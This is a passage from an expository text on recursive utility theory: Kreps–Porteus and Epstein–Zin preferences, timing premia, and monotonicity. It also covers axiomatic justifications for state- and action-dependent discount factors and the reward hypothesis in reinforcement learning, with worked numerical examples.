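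Certainty equivalents are also harder to estimate than expected values. Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, point out that a nonlinear function of a sample average is a biased estimate of the same function of the true mean. With only one sample, the entropic formula returns the sample itself, so the estimates average to the expected value and the risk aversion disappears.

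### Temporal lotteries and the Kreps–Porteus theorem

A lottery over reward streams gives the probability of each stream but not when the agent learns which one it will get. David Kreps and Evan Porteus added this timing by defining temporal lotteries backward from the last step, T. At step T, a temporal lottery is a reward. At any earlier step, it is a pair (r, m), where r is the current reward and m is a lottery over the next step's temporal lotteries. The result is a probability tree that records when each uncertainty is resolved.

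For example, suppose an agent gets nothing at steps 0 and 1, and a fair coin decides whether it gets 10 or 0 at step 2. If the toss happens at step 1, the tree splits there, and each branch leads to a known payment. If the toss happens at step 2, the tree has a single branch until then. Both trees give the streams (0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 0) a probability of one half each, but they are different temporal lotteries.

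The framework in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978), simplified here so that preferences do not depend on past rewards, applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately at each step to lotteries over that step's temporal lotteries. Independence therefore covers only mixtures of lotteries that resolve at the same step. A further axiom, temporal consistency, links the steps by requiring that the agent prefer (r, m) to (r, m′) today if and only if it will prefer m to m′ tomorrow.

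A family of rankings satisfies these axioms if and only if there are functions U_t such that the agent ranks the lotteries of each step by the expected value of U_t, and

U_t(r, m) = h_t(r, E_m[U_{t+1}])

where h_t is continuous and strictly increasing in its second argument.

The proof resembles the derivation of Koopmans' aggregator. At each step, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms provide a function U_t whose expected value ranks the lotteries. If m and m′ have the same expected U_{t+1}, the agent will be indifferent between them tomorrow, so by temporal consistency it is indifferent between (r, m) and (r, m′) today. The lottery m therefore affects U_t only through its expected U_{t+1}.

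Whether the agent prefers to learn its future early depends on the curvature of h in its second argument. Suppose that a reward r comes first and a future worth x or y follows, with equal probability. If the agent learns which future it has before it receives r, the prospect is worth ½h(r, x) + ½h(r, y). If it learns afterwards, the prospect is worth h(r, ½x + ½y). The first is larger for all x and y when h is convex, so the agent prefers early resolution. If h is concave, it prefers late resolution. If h is linear, as in expected utility over streams, it is indifferent.

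*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) emphasises that an agent that cares about timing still satisfies the independence axiom, as long as the axiom applies to temporal lotteries. The agent gives up the principle that two lotteries with the same final probabilities are equally good regardless of when the uncertainty resolves.

To return to the form with a certainty equivalent, write U = φ(V) for an increasing function φ. A common special case of the theorem is then

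V = u(r) + β φ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)])

Here u and β determine how the agent ranks deterministic streams, and φ determines its attitude to risk. Setting φ(x) = −exp(−θx) gives the entropic certainty equivalent.

### What early news is worth

To calculate the effect of timing in the two coin trees, let V = r + β CE(V′), where CE is the entropic certainty equivalent, β = 0.9 and θ = 0.2.

| | Coin tossed at step 1 | Coin tossed at step 2 |
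|---|---|---|
| Value at step 1 | 9 or 0 | 0.9 × CE(10 or 0) = 0.9 × 2.83 = 2.55 |
| Value at step 0 | 0.9 × CE(9 or 0) = 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43 | 0.9 × 2.55 = 2.29 |

The agent would give up about 0.14 of reward at step 0 to have the coin tossed a step earlier, although it has no decision to make in between. With an early toss, it discounts the prize from 10 to 9 before it applies the certainty equivalent. For small risks, the entropic formula subtracts about θ/2 times the variance from the mean. Scaling a gamble by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81, so the risk penalty shrinks proportionally more than the prize.

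With β = 1 the difference disappears, and both trees are worth 2.83. The reason is clearest if we write Y = exp(−θV), which turns the recursion into

Y = exp(−θr)·(E[Y′])^β

When β = 1, Y is the expected value of exp(−θ × total reward), which depends only on the probabilities of the streams. When β < 1, the power is applied between successive expectations, so Y also depends on which expectation averages over the coin. Stachurski and Zhang (2026), in *Isomorphic Dynamic Programs*, use a correspondence of this kind to transfer results about optimal policies from the entropic form, which they call risk-sensitive, to a multiplicative Kreps–Porteus form.

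### The Epstein–Zin formula

The best-known utility of the Kreps–Porteus kind comes from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. The rewards are levels of consumption and have to be positive:

V = [(1 − β) r^ρ + β (E[(V′)^α])^(ρ/α)]^(1/ρ)

The factor 1 − β fixes the scale so that a constant stream of r is worth exactly r. The other parameters are:

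- **β**, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future.
- **ρ**, below 1, sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, EIS = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which the ratio of future to present consumption rises when future consumption becomes 1% cheaper relative to present consumption. A low EIS means that the agent wants a smooth path.
- **α**, below 1, sets relative risk aversion, RRA = 1 − α.

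The power formulas apply when ρ and α are nonzero. If either is zero, logarithms replace the corresponding powers. The certainty equivalent of V′ is (E[(V′)^α])^(1/α). For a coin toss between constant consumption of 100 and constant consumption of 50, it is 70.7 at an RRA of 1, 66.7 at 2 and 54.0 at 10, regardless of the EIS. α has no effect when consumption streams carry no risk.

Expected discounted utility is the case ρ = α. The exponent ρ/α is then 1, and raising both sides to the power α gives

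V^α = (1 − β) r^α + β E[(V′)^α]

Dividing by α and writing v for V^α/α, which increases with V, gives

v = (1 − β) r^α/α + β E[v′]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with u(r) = (1 − β) r^α/α. Since ρ = α, RRA = 1/EIS. An agent with an RRA of 10 must have an EIS of 0.1, so anyone who dislikes gambles that much must also resist almost any shift of consumption between dates. Rational choice does not seem to require this connection, and financial economists wanted to remove it because fitting asset-price data appeared to require both a high RRA and an EIS above 1.

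As a side effect of separating relative risk aversion (RRA) from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), the agent prefers early resolution of uncertainty if and only if RRA > 1/EIS. The two parameters that set the agent's attitudes to risk and smoothing therefore also set its attitude to timing.

### Would anyone pay that much?

Larry Epstein later questioned how economists were using the formula. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) ask what fraction of consumption, now and in every later period, an agent would give up to have all its lifetime risk resolved next month. They call this fraction the timing premium and compute it for parameters from published asset-pricing models. The risk is in consumption, not income, so the agent cannot use the early information to plan better.

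| Model of consumption | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, independent | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent risk | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The long-run risk model, due to Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, adds a small, slowly changing component x to monthly consumption growth. Each month x keeps a fraction a of its previous value and receives a shock φ times as large as the ordinary shock to growth, which has standard deviation σ. When the EIS is 1 and volatility is constant, the timing premium has an exact formula:

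1 − exp[(α/2) · β²σ²/(1 − β²) · (1 + φ²β²/(1 − βa)²)]

With the model's monthly values (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, φ = 0.044, a = 0.979) and an RRA of 10, the last bracket is 1 + 3.66, where the 1 comes from ordinary shocks and the 3.66 from x. The premium is 27%, but would be about 7% without x. Most of the premium therefore comes from x, a component of growth so small that, according to Epstein and colleagues, it is hard to distinguish the model from one with independent growth using the data.

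They compare the timing premium with what the agent would pay to remove all risk, which is 38% to 57% in the long-run risk model, and attribute between two-thirds and three-quarters of the cost of risk to late resolution. That seems too high, because their measure would give roughly a half even if early resolution were worth nothing. On a logarithmic scale, the costs of late resolution and of the remaining risk add up to the total. The share of late resolution is then 40% to 48%, which is still large given that nobody can act on the news.

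Epstein and colleagues consider several replies. One, suggested by Kreps and Porteus, is that early news may help with planning decisions that the model leaves out. This is plausible in principle, but justifying the loss of a quarter of lifetime consumption would take a concrete explanation. Another reply is that waiting causes anxiety. But an anxious person should demand more compensation for a gamble when the wait is longer, and so become more willing to accept the same gamble as its date approaches. Recursive utility excludes this form of dynamic inconsistency, so the formula cannot be capturing anxiety.

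Introspection about such an artificial choice may also have no value as evidence. Epstein and colleagues accept that it is subjective, but they had found no market or experimental evidence about the strength of the preference. The experiments they knew of tested only whether people prefer early or late resolution. Many people decline to learn useful medical test results, which suggests that early news can cause distress.

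Setting the EIS close to 1/RRA makes the timing premium small, but with a high RRA this requires an EIS well below 1, and the long-run risk model then predicts an interest rate that is too high or too volatile. Disappointment aversion, which penalises outcomes below the certainty equivalent, roughly doubles premia in the model with independent growth under one way of matching the parameters and raises them much more under another. Epstein regards the timing premium as a drawback of separating risk aversion from the EIS. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the size of the premium. At 25% or more the objection seems convincing, though it counts against particular parameters more than against the formula.

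### Refusing to pay at all

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, goes further and argues that a rational agent should pay nothing for information it cannot use. The obvious way to achieve this is to apply the certainty equivalent only once, to the whole discounted sum:

V = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θ(r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …))]

Both coin trees are now worth 2.56, but the agent may not follow its own plans. Suppose it can choose at step 2 between a sure 2.9 and the toss for 10 or 0. At step 0 the toss is worth 2.56 and the sure payment is worth 0.81 × 2.9 = 2.35, so the agent plans to take the toss. If it applies the same rule afresh at step 2, the toss is worth 2.83, so it takes the 2.9. The choice changes because discounting shrinks distant gambles, and this kind of risk aversion takes a smaller fraction off the expected value of a smaller gamble.

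The agent can keep to its plan by using θβ^t instead of θ at step t, but then its risk aversion depends on t. Traeger notes that engineers who used discounted objectives of this kind found control rules with a strange dependence on time, and he attributes it to this changing risk aversion. The recursive version with a fixed θ avoids the problem, but its agent will give up reward for information it cannot use.

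Traeger's solution is to set β = 1. If an agent has some risk aversion beyond its preference for smooth rewards over time, does not care when uncertainty is resolved, and treats risk the same way at every date, its rate of pure time preference must be zero. The agent still gives uncertain future rewards less weight because of the risk. Traeger assumes a finite horizon, where undiscounted sums cause no difficulty, but over an infinite horizon they can diverge.

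Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, state that no existing model of dynamic preferences combines the three properties in their title. Traeger's model appears to be an exception, but it gives up discounting. Kubler and colleagues find conditions under which another model has all three properties in the problem of dividing wealth between consumption and investments.

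### Plans that are better in every outcome

Suppose that in every possible outcome, the agent ranks the stream from plan B above the stream from plan A. Monotonicity requires the agent to prefer B, but Epstein–Zin utility can violate this.

Suppose β = ½, the EIS is 2 (ρ = ½) and the RRA is 1.5 (α = −½). Each plan gives a sure reward today, and then one coin toss sets the reward for every later step.

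| | Today | Later, heads | Later, tails | Value of the heads stream | Value of the tails stream | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4 | 144 | 16 | 49 | 9 | 16 |
| Plan B | 36 | 81 | 1 | 56.25 | 12.25 | 15.21 |

With these parameters, the value of a sure stream is the square of the average of the square roots of today's reward and the later reward. For example, plan A is worth ((2 + 12)/2)² = 49 if the coin lands heads. Plan B is worth more than plan A on either result, so an agent that learned the result before today's reward would choose B. An agent that chooses before the toss has to use the certainty equivalent of the later reward, whose square root is the harmonic mean of the square roots of the two possible rewards. The harmonic mean is 6 for plan A, from 12 and 4, and 1.8 for plan B, from 9 and 1. The plans are then worth ((2 + 6)/2)² = 16 and ((6 + 1.8)/2)²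 = 15.21, so this agent chooses A.

A preference about when uncertainty resolves can't explain the reversal, since both plans resolve at the same moment. It happens because B moves consumption from the future to the present, and relative risk aversion makes a gamble less attractive when the agent has less to fall back on.

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, determined which recursive preferences over temporal lotteries with an infinite horizon satisfy monotonicity. On a suitable scale of value, there are only two forms:

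1. V = u(r) + β CE(V′), with a constant β between 0 and 1. The certainty equivalent must be translation-invariant, meaning that CE(X + k) = CE(X) + k for any constant k.
2. V = u(r) + b(r) CE(V′), with a discount factor b(r) between 0 and 1 that depends on the current reward. The certainty equivalent must be translation-invariant and also scale-invariant, meaning that CE(kX) = k CE(X) for any k > 0.

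It is easy to see why an additive aggregator needs translation invariance. Let one plan start with r and continue with an uncertain value X. Let another start with r′ and continue with X + k, choosing k so that βk = u(r) − u(r′). The two plans are equally good in every outcome, so monotonicity makes them equally good before the outcome is known:

u(r) + β CE(X) = u(r′) + β CE(X + k)

This simplifies to CE(X + k) = CE(X) + k. If the discount factor depends on r, matching the two plans outcome by outcome requires scaling X as well as shifting it, which gives scale invariance. Showing that no other aggregators are possible is the hard part. The *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) does this by turning monotonicity into a system of functional equations.

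If the agent also satisfies the independence axiom, the list becomes shorter still. A certainty equivalent of the form φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]) is translation-invariant only when φ is linear or exponential, and it is scale-invariant as well only when φ is linear. This leaves

V = u(r) − (β/θ) log E[exp(−θV′)]

and

V = u(r) + b(r) E[V′]

The first is the risk-sensitive form, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into economics in 1995. The second is the Uzawa–Epstein form, which extends the reward-dependent discounting of the previous section to uncertain rewards. Both reduce to expected discounted utility, the first as θ tends to zero and the second when b is constant.

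Of the Epstein–Zin utilities given by the formula above, two kinds survive. One is ρ = α, the expected-utility case. The other is an EIS of 1, where taking logarithms gives

log V = (1 − β) log r + (β/α) log E[exp(α log V′)]

This is the risk-sensitive form with θ = −α. The 27% timing premium came from this case, so monotonicity does not address the objection to timing premia.

Bommier and Le Grand (2013), in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion*, had already argued for the risk-sensitive form because it is the only stationary and monotone class of Kreps–Porteus preferences that is well ordered by risk aversion. In this form, θ can vary without changing the ranking of sure streams, whereas in the Uzawa–Epstein form with a varying b, that ranking already fixes the attitude to risk.

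The risk-sensitive form also has a drawback, because the meaning of θ depends on the units of reward. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, θ must be divided by ten to keep the agent's choices the same. With θ = 0.2 and u(r) = r, a coin toss between 0 and any prize, however large, is worth less than (log 2)/0.2 ≈ 3.47. Epstein–Zin utility does not depend on units in this way, since multiplying all consumption by ten multiplies V by ten. Still, dependence on units seems a smaller drawback than choosing a plan that is worse in every outcome, at least when rewards stay within a known range.

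### When the probabilities are unknown

All of this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Under ambiguity, it does not trust any single estimate of them. Under the maxmin rule, for example, it considers a set of probability distributions and values each plan by the distribution that is worst for that plan.

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2024) shows that monotonicity is similarly restrictive under ambiguity. The agent faces a new shock at every step and learns nothing about its distribution from earlier ones. If the agent's preferences are recursive and monotone, then V = u(r) + β I(V′) with a translation-invariant I, so making every outcome better by the same amount cannot change how much the agent dislikes ambiguity. This rules out many models that economists had considered flexible. In the smooth ambiguity model, for instance,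 the function for ambiguity attitude has to be exponential, just as φ had to be under risk.

A second formula represents the same preferences by applying a different certainty equivalent, I₀, once to the whole discounted sum. Marinacci and colleagues prove that I determines I₀ uniquely. I and I₀ must satisfy a consistency condition, which generalises the rule that an average of conditional averages equals the overall average.

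How much survives also depends on what it means to delay an uncertain plan by one step. Marinacci and colleagues delay both the reward and the news. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, delays the reward but leaves the news at its original date, and requires that this delay never change how the agent ranks plans. The risk-sensitive agent with β = 0.9 and θ = 0.2 violates this requirement. It prefers a sure 2.9 at step 1 to a coin toss for 10 or 0, which is worth 2.83. If both payments move to step 2 but the toss stays at step 1, the sure payment is worth 2.61 at step 1 and the toss 2.70, so the agent now prefers the toss.

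Kochov shows that this stronger stationarity requires the certainty equivalent to be translation-invariant and scale-invariant, and the aggregator to have the form u(r) + b(r)v. The maxmin rule and expected value satisfy both invariance conditions. Koopmans' axioms allowed a much wider range of aggregators for deterministic streams, but Kochov warns that many of the aggregators economists later used from that range violate the stronger stationarity when combined with expected utility or the maxmin rule.

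## Expected utility in Markov decision processes: why the discount factor may depend on state and action

Monotonicity and the independence axiom together allow only two forms of recursive utility. In one of them, u(r) + b(r)E[V′], the discount factor b(r) varies with the current reward. Almost the same formula describes the value functions a rational agent could have in a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use the expected discounted sum of rewards with one fixed γ, because it is convenient and works well for games and other clearly defined tasks. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a more general form from seven axioms. In this form, the discount factor may depend on the state and action, and it may sometimes exceed 1.

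### Ranking pairs of a state and a policy

Pitis ranks prospects, where a prospect (s, Π) consists of a starting state s and a policy Π that may be stochastic and may change over time. To rank trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that actually occur, we would sometimes have to guess how the agent would have behaved in a dangerous region that it risked entering but didn't. A ranking of policies alone would depend on where the agent is, since one policy may be better than another in some regions and worse in others.

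Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the date or on anything that happened before s. A modeler can arrange this by putting more of the history into the state. The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to lotteries over prospects. They guarantee a utility U whose expected value ranks these lotteries. For the other three, write aΠ for the policy that takes action a first and then follows Π:

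- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between them. What a policy would do in states that it never reaches makes no difference.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers (s, aΠ) to (s, aΩ) if and only if, after taking a but before learning the next state, it prefers to continue with Π rather than Ω.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and Ω from then on, the utility of this plan approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

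A real agent chooses only among prospects that start in its current state, so lotteries over different starting states are hypothetical. Pitis imagines an agent that chooses from behind a veil of ignorance, before it has a state, and compares this agent with a designer who can set an agent's internal state. Even so, he admits that anyone's preferences over prospects are hard to observe.

### The affine Bellman relation

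The main result can be derived in a few lines. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider how the agent ranks the policies Π it might follow after taking a.

1. Before the action, the agent ranks them by U(s, aΠ).
2. After the action, it ranks them by E[U(s′, Π)], where s′ is the random next state.
3. By dynamic consistency, these two rankings are the same.
4. Both functions represent this ranking as expected utilities, and two such representations can differ only by a positive affine map, which multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant.

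The constant and the multiplier may depend on s and a, but not on Π. Calling them R(s, a) and Γ(s, a) gives

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This is a Bellman equation with a discount factor for each state and action. The proof does not require Γ to be the same everywhere or to stay below 1. It also does not use horizon continuity, but that assumption does limit Γ in the long run. If there are finitely many states and a mild technical condition holds, the expected product of the discount factors along the agent's path must shrink to zero as the path gets longer.

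Kreps and Porteus also start from expected utility and dynamic consistency, but their utility has the form h(r, E[U′]), where h can be nonlinear. In step 4, Pitis treats a coin tossed before action a and a coin that the policy tosses afterwards as the same lottery. Kreps and Porteus distinguish the two, so their agent can care about when it learns the result. The affine relation therefore depends on indifference to the timing of uncertainty, although this assumption is not explicit in any of the seven axioms.

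### The cliff example

Every MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 satisfies the seven axioms. To show that the converse fails, Pitis describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths (low, middle or high). It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb.

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
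| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Suppose an MDP with one state per path and a fixed γ could produce these numbers. One step along the middle path turns a prospect worth 80 into one worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a step along the high path must give 60 − 70γ. An agent that never jumps collects the same reward at every step, which is worth

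(70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ) on the middle path and (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) on the high path.

The difference is 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10, so whatever γ is, the middle path's value is 10 higher than the high path's, when it should be 50 lower. At γ = 0.9, the middle path's value is −20 and the high path's is −30.

A variable discount factor removes the conflict. On the high path, waiting 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps before jumping gives utilities of 70, 60, 55 and 52.5. Each extra step halves the distance to 50, which requires Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. On the middle path, each step multiplies the utility by 0.875, from 80 to 70 to 61.25, so Γ = 0.875 and R = 0. The utilities in the table determine both factors, which also shows that no single γ can fit them.

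Pitis does not explain why anyone would value the paths this way. The example proves that the axioms permit such preferences, but it is an open question whether people or designers often have them.

### A fixed discount factor for the best policy

A fixed γ can still reproduce the best policy. Let U* be the utility when the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define the reward

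R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

Adding γE[U*(s′)] back to this reward gives U*(s, a), so U* satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation. The best policy is therefore optimal in the new MDP, and its value in each state equals its true utility. Pitis calls this MDP the optimizing MDP and proves there is exactly one for each γ.

In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, the optimizing MDP gives a reward of 10 for each step along the low path, −2 along the middle path and −3 along the high path. Jumping to the middle path gives −2, and jumping to the low path gives −10. The MDP correctly values the best policy, which jumps as soon as it can, at 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path. But it values never jumping at −30 from the high path and −20 from the middle path, which puts the two in the wrong order. In the MDP, never jumping is 100 worse than the best policy from either path, while the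 true loss is 20 from the high path and 80 from the middle path.

So a fixed γ is enough to describe a perfect agent, but a designer who compares imperfect agents by their value in the MDP may choose the worse one. Pitis proves that true losses are a linear function of the losses in the MDP, which suggests that reducing losses in the MDP will tend to reduce true losses, though the function need not preserve the order of the losses. The construction also requires U*, which a designer would know only after solving the original problem. At γ = 0, for example, the reward for an action is its full long-run utility.

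### Discount factors above 1

R. F. Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983 derived almost the same recursion but concluded that the discount factor cannot exceed 1. They assigned utilities directly to trajectories, assumed that these utilities are bounded, and allowed every sequence of states and actions as a trajectory. If two trajectories have different utilities, putting the same state and action (s, a) in front of both n times multiplies the difference in utility by Γ(s, a)ⁿ. If Γ(s, a) were above 1, the difference would eventually exceed any bound.

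Pitis replies that some of these trajectories cannot occur. For example, a chess program does not need a preference about a game in which White plays the move e4 over and over. If (s, a) cannot repeat forever, the gap need not grow without limit.

In a variant of the cliff example, the agent trips with probability ½ at each step along the high path and slides down to the middle path. Let this step have R = 25 and Γ = 1.2. If the agent keeps to the high path until it trips and then jumps to the low path, its utility U satisfies

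U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ · 80)

which gives U = 182.5. If the agent never tripped, the rewards would add up to infinity, but the probability of that is zero.

The reply works only for actions that the agent cannot reliably repeat. Suppose action a returns the agent to state s with probability p. After n repetitions, the difference between two later plans has weight (pΓ)ⁿ. Horizon continuity requires this weight to approach zero as n grows, so pΓ must be below 1. In the example, pΓ is 0.6. If an action always returns the agent to the same state, then p = 1 and Γ itself must be below 1, as Meyer and Epstein would expect.

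Variable discounting was in use before anyone derived it from preferences. In 2017 Martha White proposed, for practical reasons, specifying tasks with a separate discount factor between 0 and 1 for each transition. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, so the same formula covers both episodic and continuing tasks. The factors are hard to choose because they depend on the length of a time step and small changes matter. For example, raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by 11%. Pitis suggests asking designers instead for the discounted number of times each state should lead to each other state. These numbers do not depend on the length of a time step, and an error in one of them has only a proportional effect on the value.

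### The reward hypothesis and the plain sum

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This is trivially true if a goal is just a policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that, for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a reward of +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for any other is enough. The hypothesis becomes a substantial claim when a goal also includes a ranking of the policies that fall short of it.

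They apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start in s. Under this axiom, L after τ is at least as good as M after τ if and only if L is at least as good as M. The motivation is that in a Markov world the current state is enough to predict the future, so it should also be enough to compare futures.

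By the same affine argument, the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ must be

u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

with a positive multiplier m(t). Memorylessness replaces a separate utility for every trajectory with two numbers for every transition, but does not lead to a plain sum.

For example, suppose an agent makes two choices in a row. At the first, option A has r = 2 and m = 0.5, and option B has r = 1 and m = 1. At the second, the options are worth 10 and 8. A would be better if the process stopped after the first choice, and 10 is better than 8 whatever came before. Yet A followed by 10 is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while B followed by 8 is worth 1 + 1 × 8 = 9. The sequence with the worse option at each choice is worth more, which cannot happen when utilities add up.

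A plain sum needs the stronger additivity axiom. Suppose that two lotteries each give, with the same probability p, a future that starts in state s. If the same trajectory leads to s in both, replacing it with another must not change which lottery is better, even if the lotteries also differ in what happens with probability 1 − p. To see that this forces m = 1, start from an equal chance of τ or of stopping at once, and write the same lottery down twice, in opposite orders. Put t in front of the first item of each copy. The copies must remain equally good, so

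½[r(t) + m(t)u(τ)] + ½ · 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ)

and m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring discounting back in through the environment. If the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, an undiscounted sum has the same expected value as a discounted one.

They also identify a condition that simplifies rewards further. If only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in figure skating, each state s has a potential φ(s), and the utility of a trajectory is the potential of its last state minus that of its first.

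### The axiom that makes γ constant

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories of observations and actions, without assuming anything about the environment. The axiom that they add to the usual four, Temporal γ-Indifference, makes the size of the discount factor part of the preference. For any transition t and any two lotteries A and B over histories, the agent must be indifferent between

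- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B with probability γ/(1 + γ), and
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A with probability γ/(1 + γ).

Here γ stands for γ(t), which may depend on t. In terms of utility, the condition is

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the condition holds if and only if a transition t followed by a future with utility u has utility r(t) + γ(t)u. Putting t in front of two futures therefore multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). If γ(t) = 1, an agent that faces two histories with equal probability is indifferent to which one gets the extra transition t.

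| Condition added to expected utility | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| Pitis's three axioms | positive, may exceed 1, with discounting in the long run |
| Memorylessness | positive, may exceed 1 |
| Temporal γ-Indifference | between 0 and 1 for each transition |
| Temporal γ-Indifference with the same γ for every transition | constant |
| Additivity | 1 |

The standard discounted sum therefore needs the fourth condition, with γ below 1. Under this condition, the gap in utility between any two futures must shrink by the same proportion whatever happens first. This is exactly what a fixed γ assumes, but the condition gives little independent reason to accept that assumption. Memorylessness is easier to justify, but it does not imply a fixed γ. Pitis (2019) knew of no direct axiomatic justification for the standard MDP as a model of rationality in general.

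Bowling and colleagues treat memorylessness as equivalent to their own axiom with γ(t) ≥ 0. The equivalence does not quite hold at γ(t) = 0, which makes all futures after t equally good, whereas memorylessness requires a better future to remain better. Their proof also requires γ(t) to be positive. This matters because their framework ends an episode by setting the discount factor to 0.

The approaches also differ over tasks that never end. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if its distribution over histories is at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that this rule lets preferences between the two policies' outcomes oscillate as long as they eventually settle. They may never settle, as when γ = 1 and the rewards 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, … are compared with a stream of zeros. The running total alternates between 1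 and −1, so neither stream becomes permanently better. Pitis's horizon continuity avoids such cases, but it also rules out ranking policies by their long-run average reward, which the rule of Bowling and colleagues can handle. It does so because following a good policy for any finite number of steps and then a bad one gives the bad policy's average.

### Goals that do not fit

These axioms also show why some goals have no reward function of the required kind. If someone insists on a particular action in a state that the policy never reaches, no reward function can express that preference, because policies that differ only in that state produce the same outcomes. If someone wants different actions in two states but does not mind which action is taken in which state, the right action in the second state depends on the action chosen in the first, which violates memorylessness.

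Constraints conflict with independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible without its expected safety score falling below 0. Plan A has earnings of 1 and a safety score of 0, and plan B has earnings of 3 and a safety score of −1. The taxi should follow A because B breaks the constraint. Now mix each plan equally with plan C, which has earnings of 0 and a safety score of 1. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the mixture with B is better because its expected earnings are 1.5 rather than 0.5. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that constrained objectives can fall outside the hypothesis.

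Other objections concern completeness and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject the idea that some values are incomparable or share no common measure. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy cannot always be compared has a goal that no single reward can express. This disagreement seems more basic than the one over γ, since a variable discount factor does not resolve it.

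### Discounting and risk neutrality

Economists usually derive discounting for payment streams without uncertainty. Axioms that apply directly to random payments can also determine the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose that adding the same random payment to two options never changes which is better. Let C pay 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and let C′ pay 10 on tails and 0 otherwise, so that the agent finds C and C′ equally good. Suppose the agent preferred a sure 5 to either. Since 5 is better than C′, adding 5 to both makes 10 better than 5 + C′. Since 5 is also better than C, adding C′ to both makes 5 + C′ better than C + C′, which always pays 10. Then 10 would be better than 10, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a preference for the coin toss, so the agent must value the toss at exactly 5. The condition excludes risk aversion because it makes C′ worth no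 more to an agent that already holds C, even though C′ would remove that agent's risk.

Matthew Sobel, an operations researcher, had earlier concluded that the axioms for discounting imply risk neutrality in this sense. Sobel (2024) qualifies that conclusion, which depends on both an axiom called decomposition and its converse. Together they allow one to take utility to be linear, which makes the agent risk-neutral. Without the converse, utility is a weakly increasing function of a linear one, and an agent can discount without being risk-neutral.

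The affine Bellman relation makes an agent risk-neutral only in units of R. If R rises less than proportionally with money, the agent still dislikes gambles over the money it receives in a single step. With a constant Γ, however, it is indifferent to whether good luck at one step makes good luck at the next more likely, so it cannot have the correlation aversion of the risk-sensitive agents in the previous section.

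### The entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The usual rule, the softmax or Boltzmann policy, makes the probability π(a) proportional to exp(ηQ(s, a)), where a larger η favours the best action more strongly. (The usual symbol is β, which stands for a discount factor elsewhere in this subject.) Algorithms such as soft actor-critic also add a bonus for randomness, so that the value of a state becomes

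V(s) = Σ π(a)Q(s, a) + H(π)/η

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. For the softmax policy this simplifies to

V(s) = (1/η) log Σ exp(ηQ(s, a))

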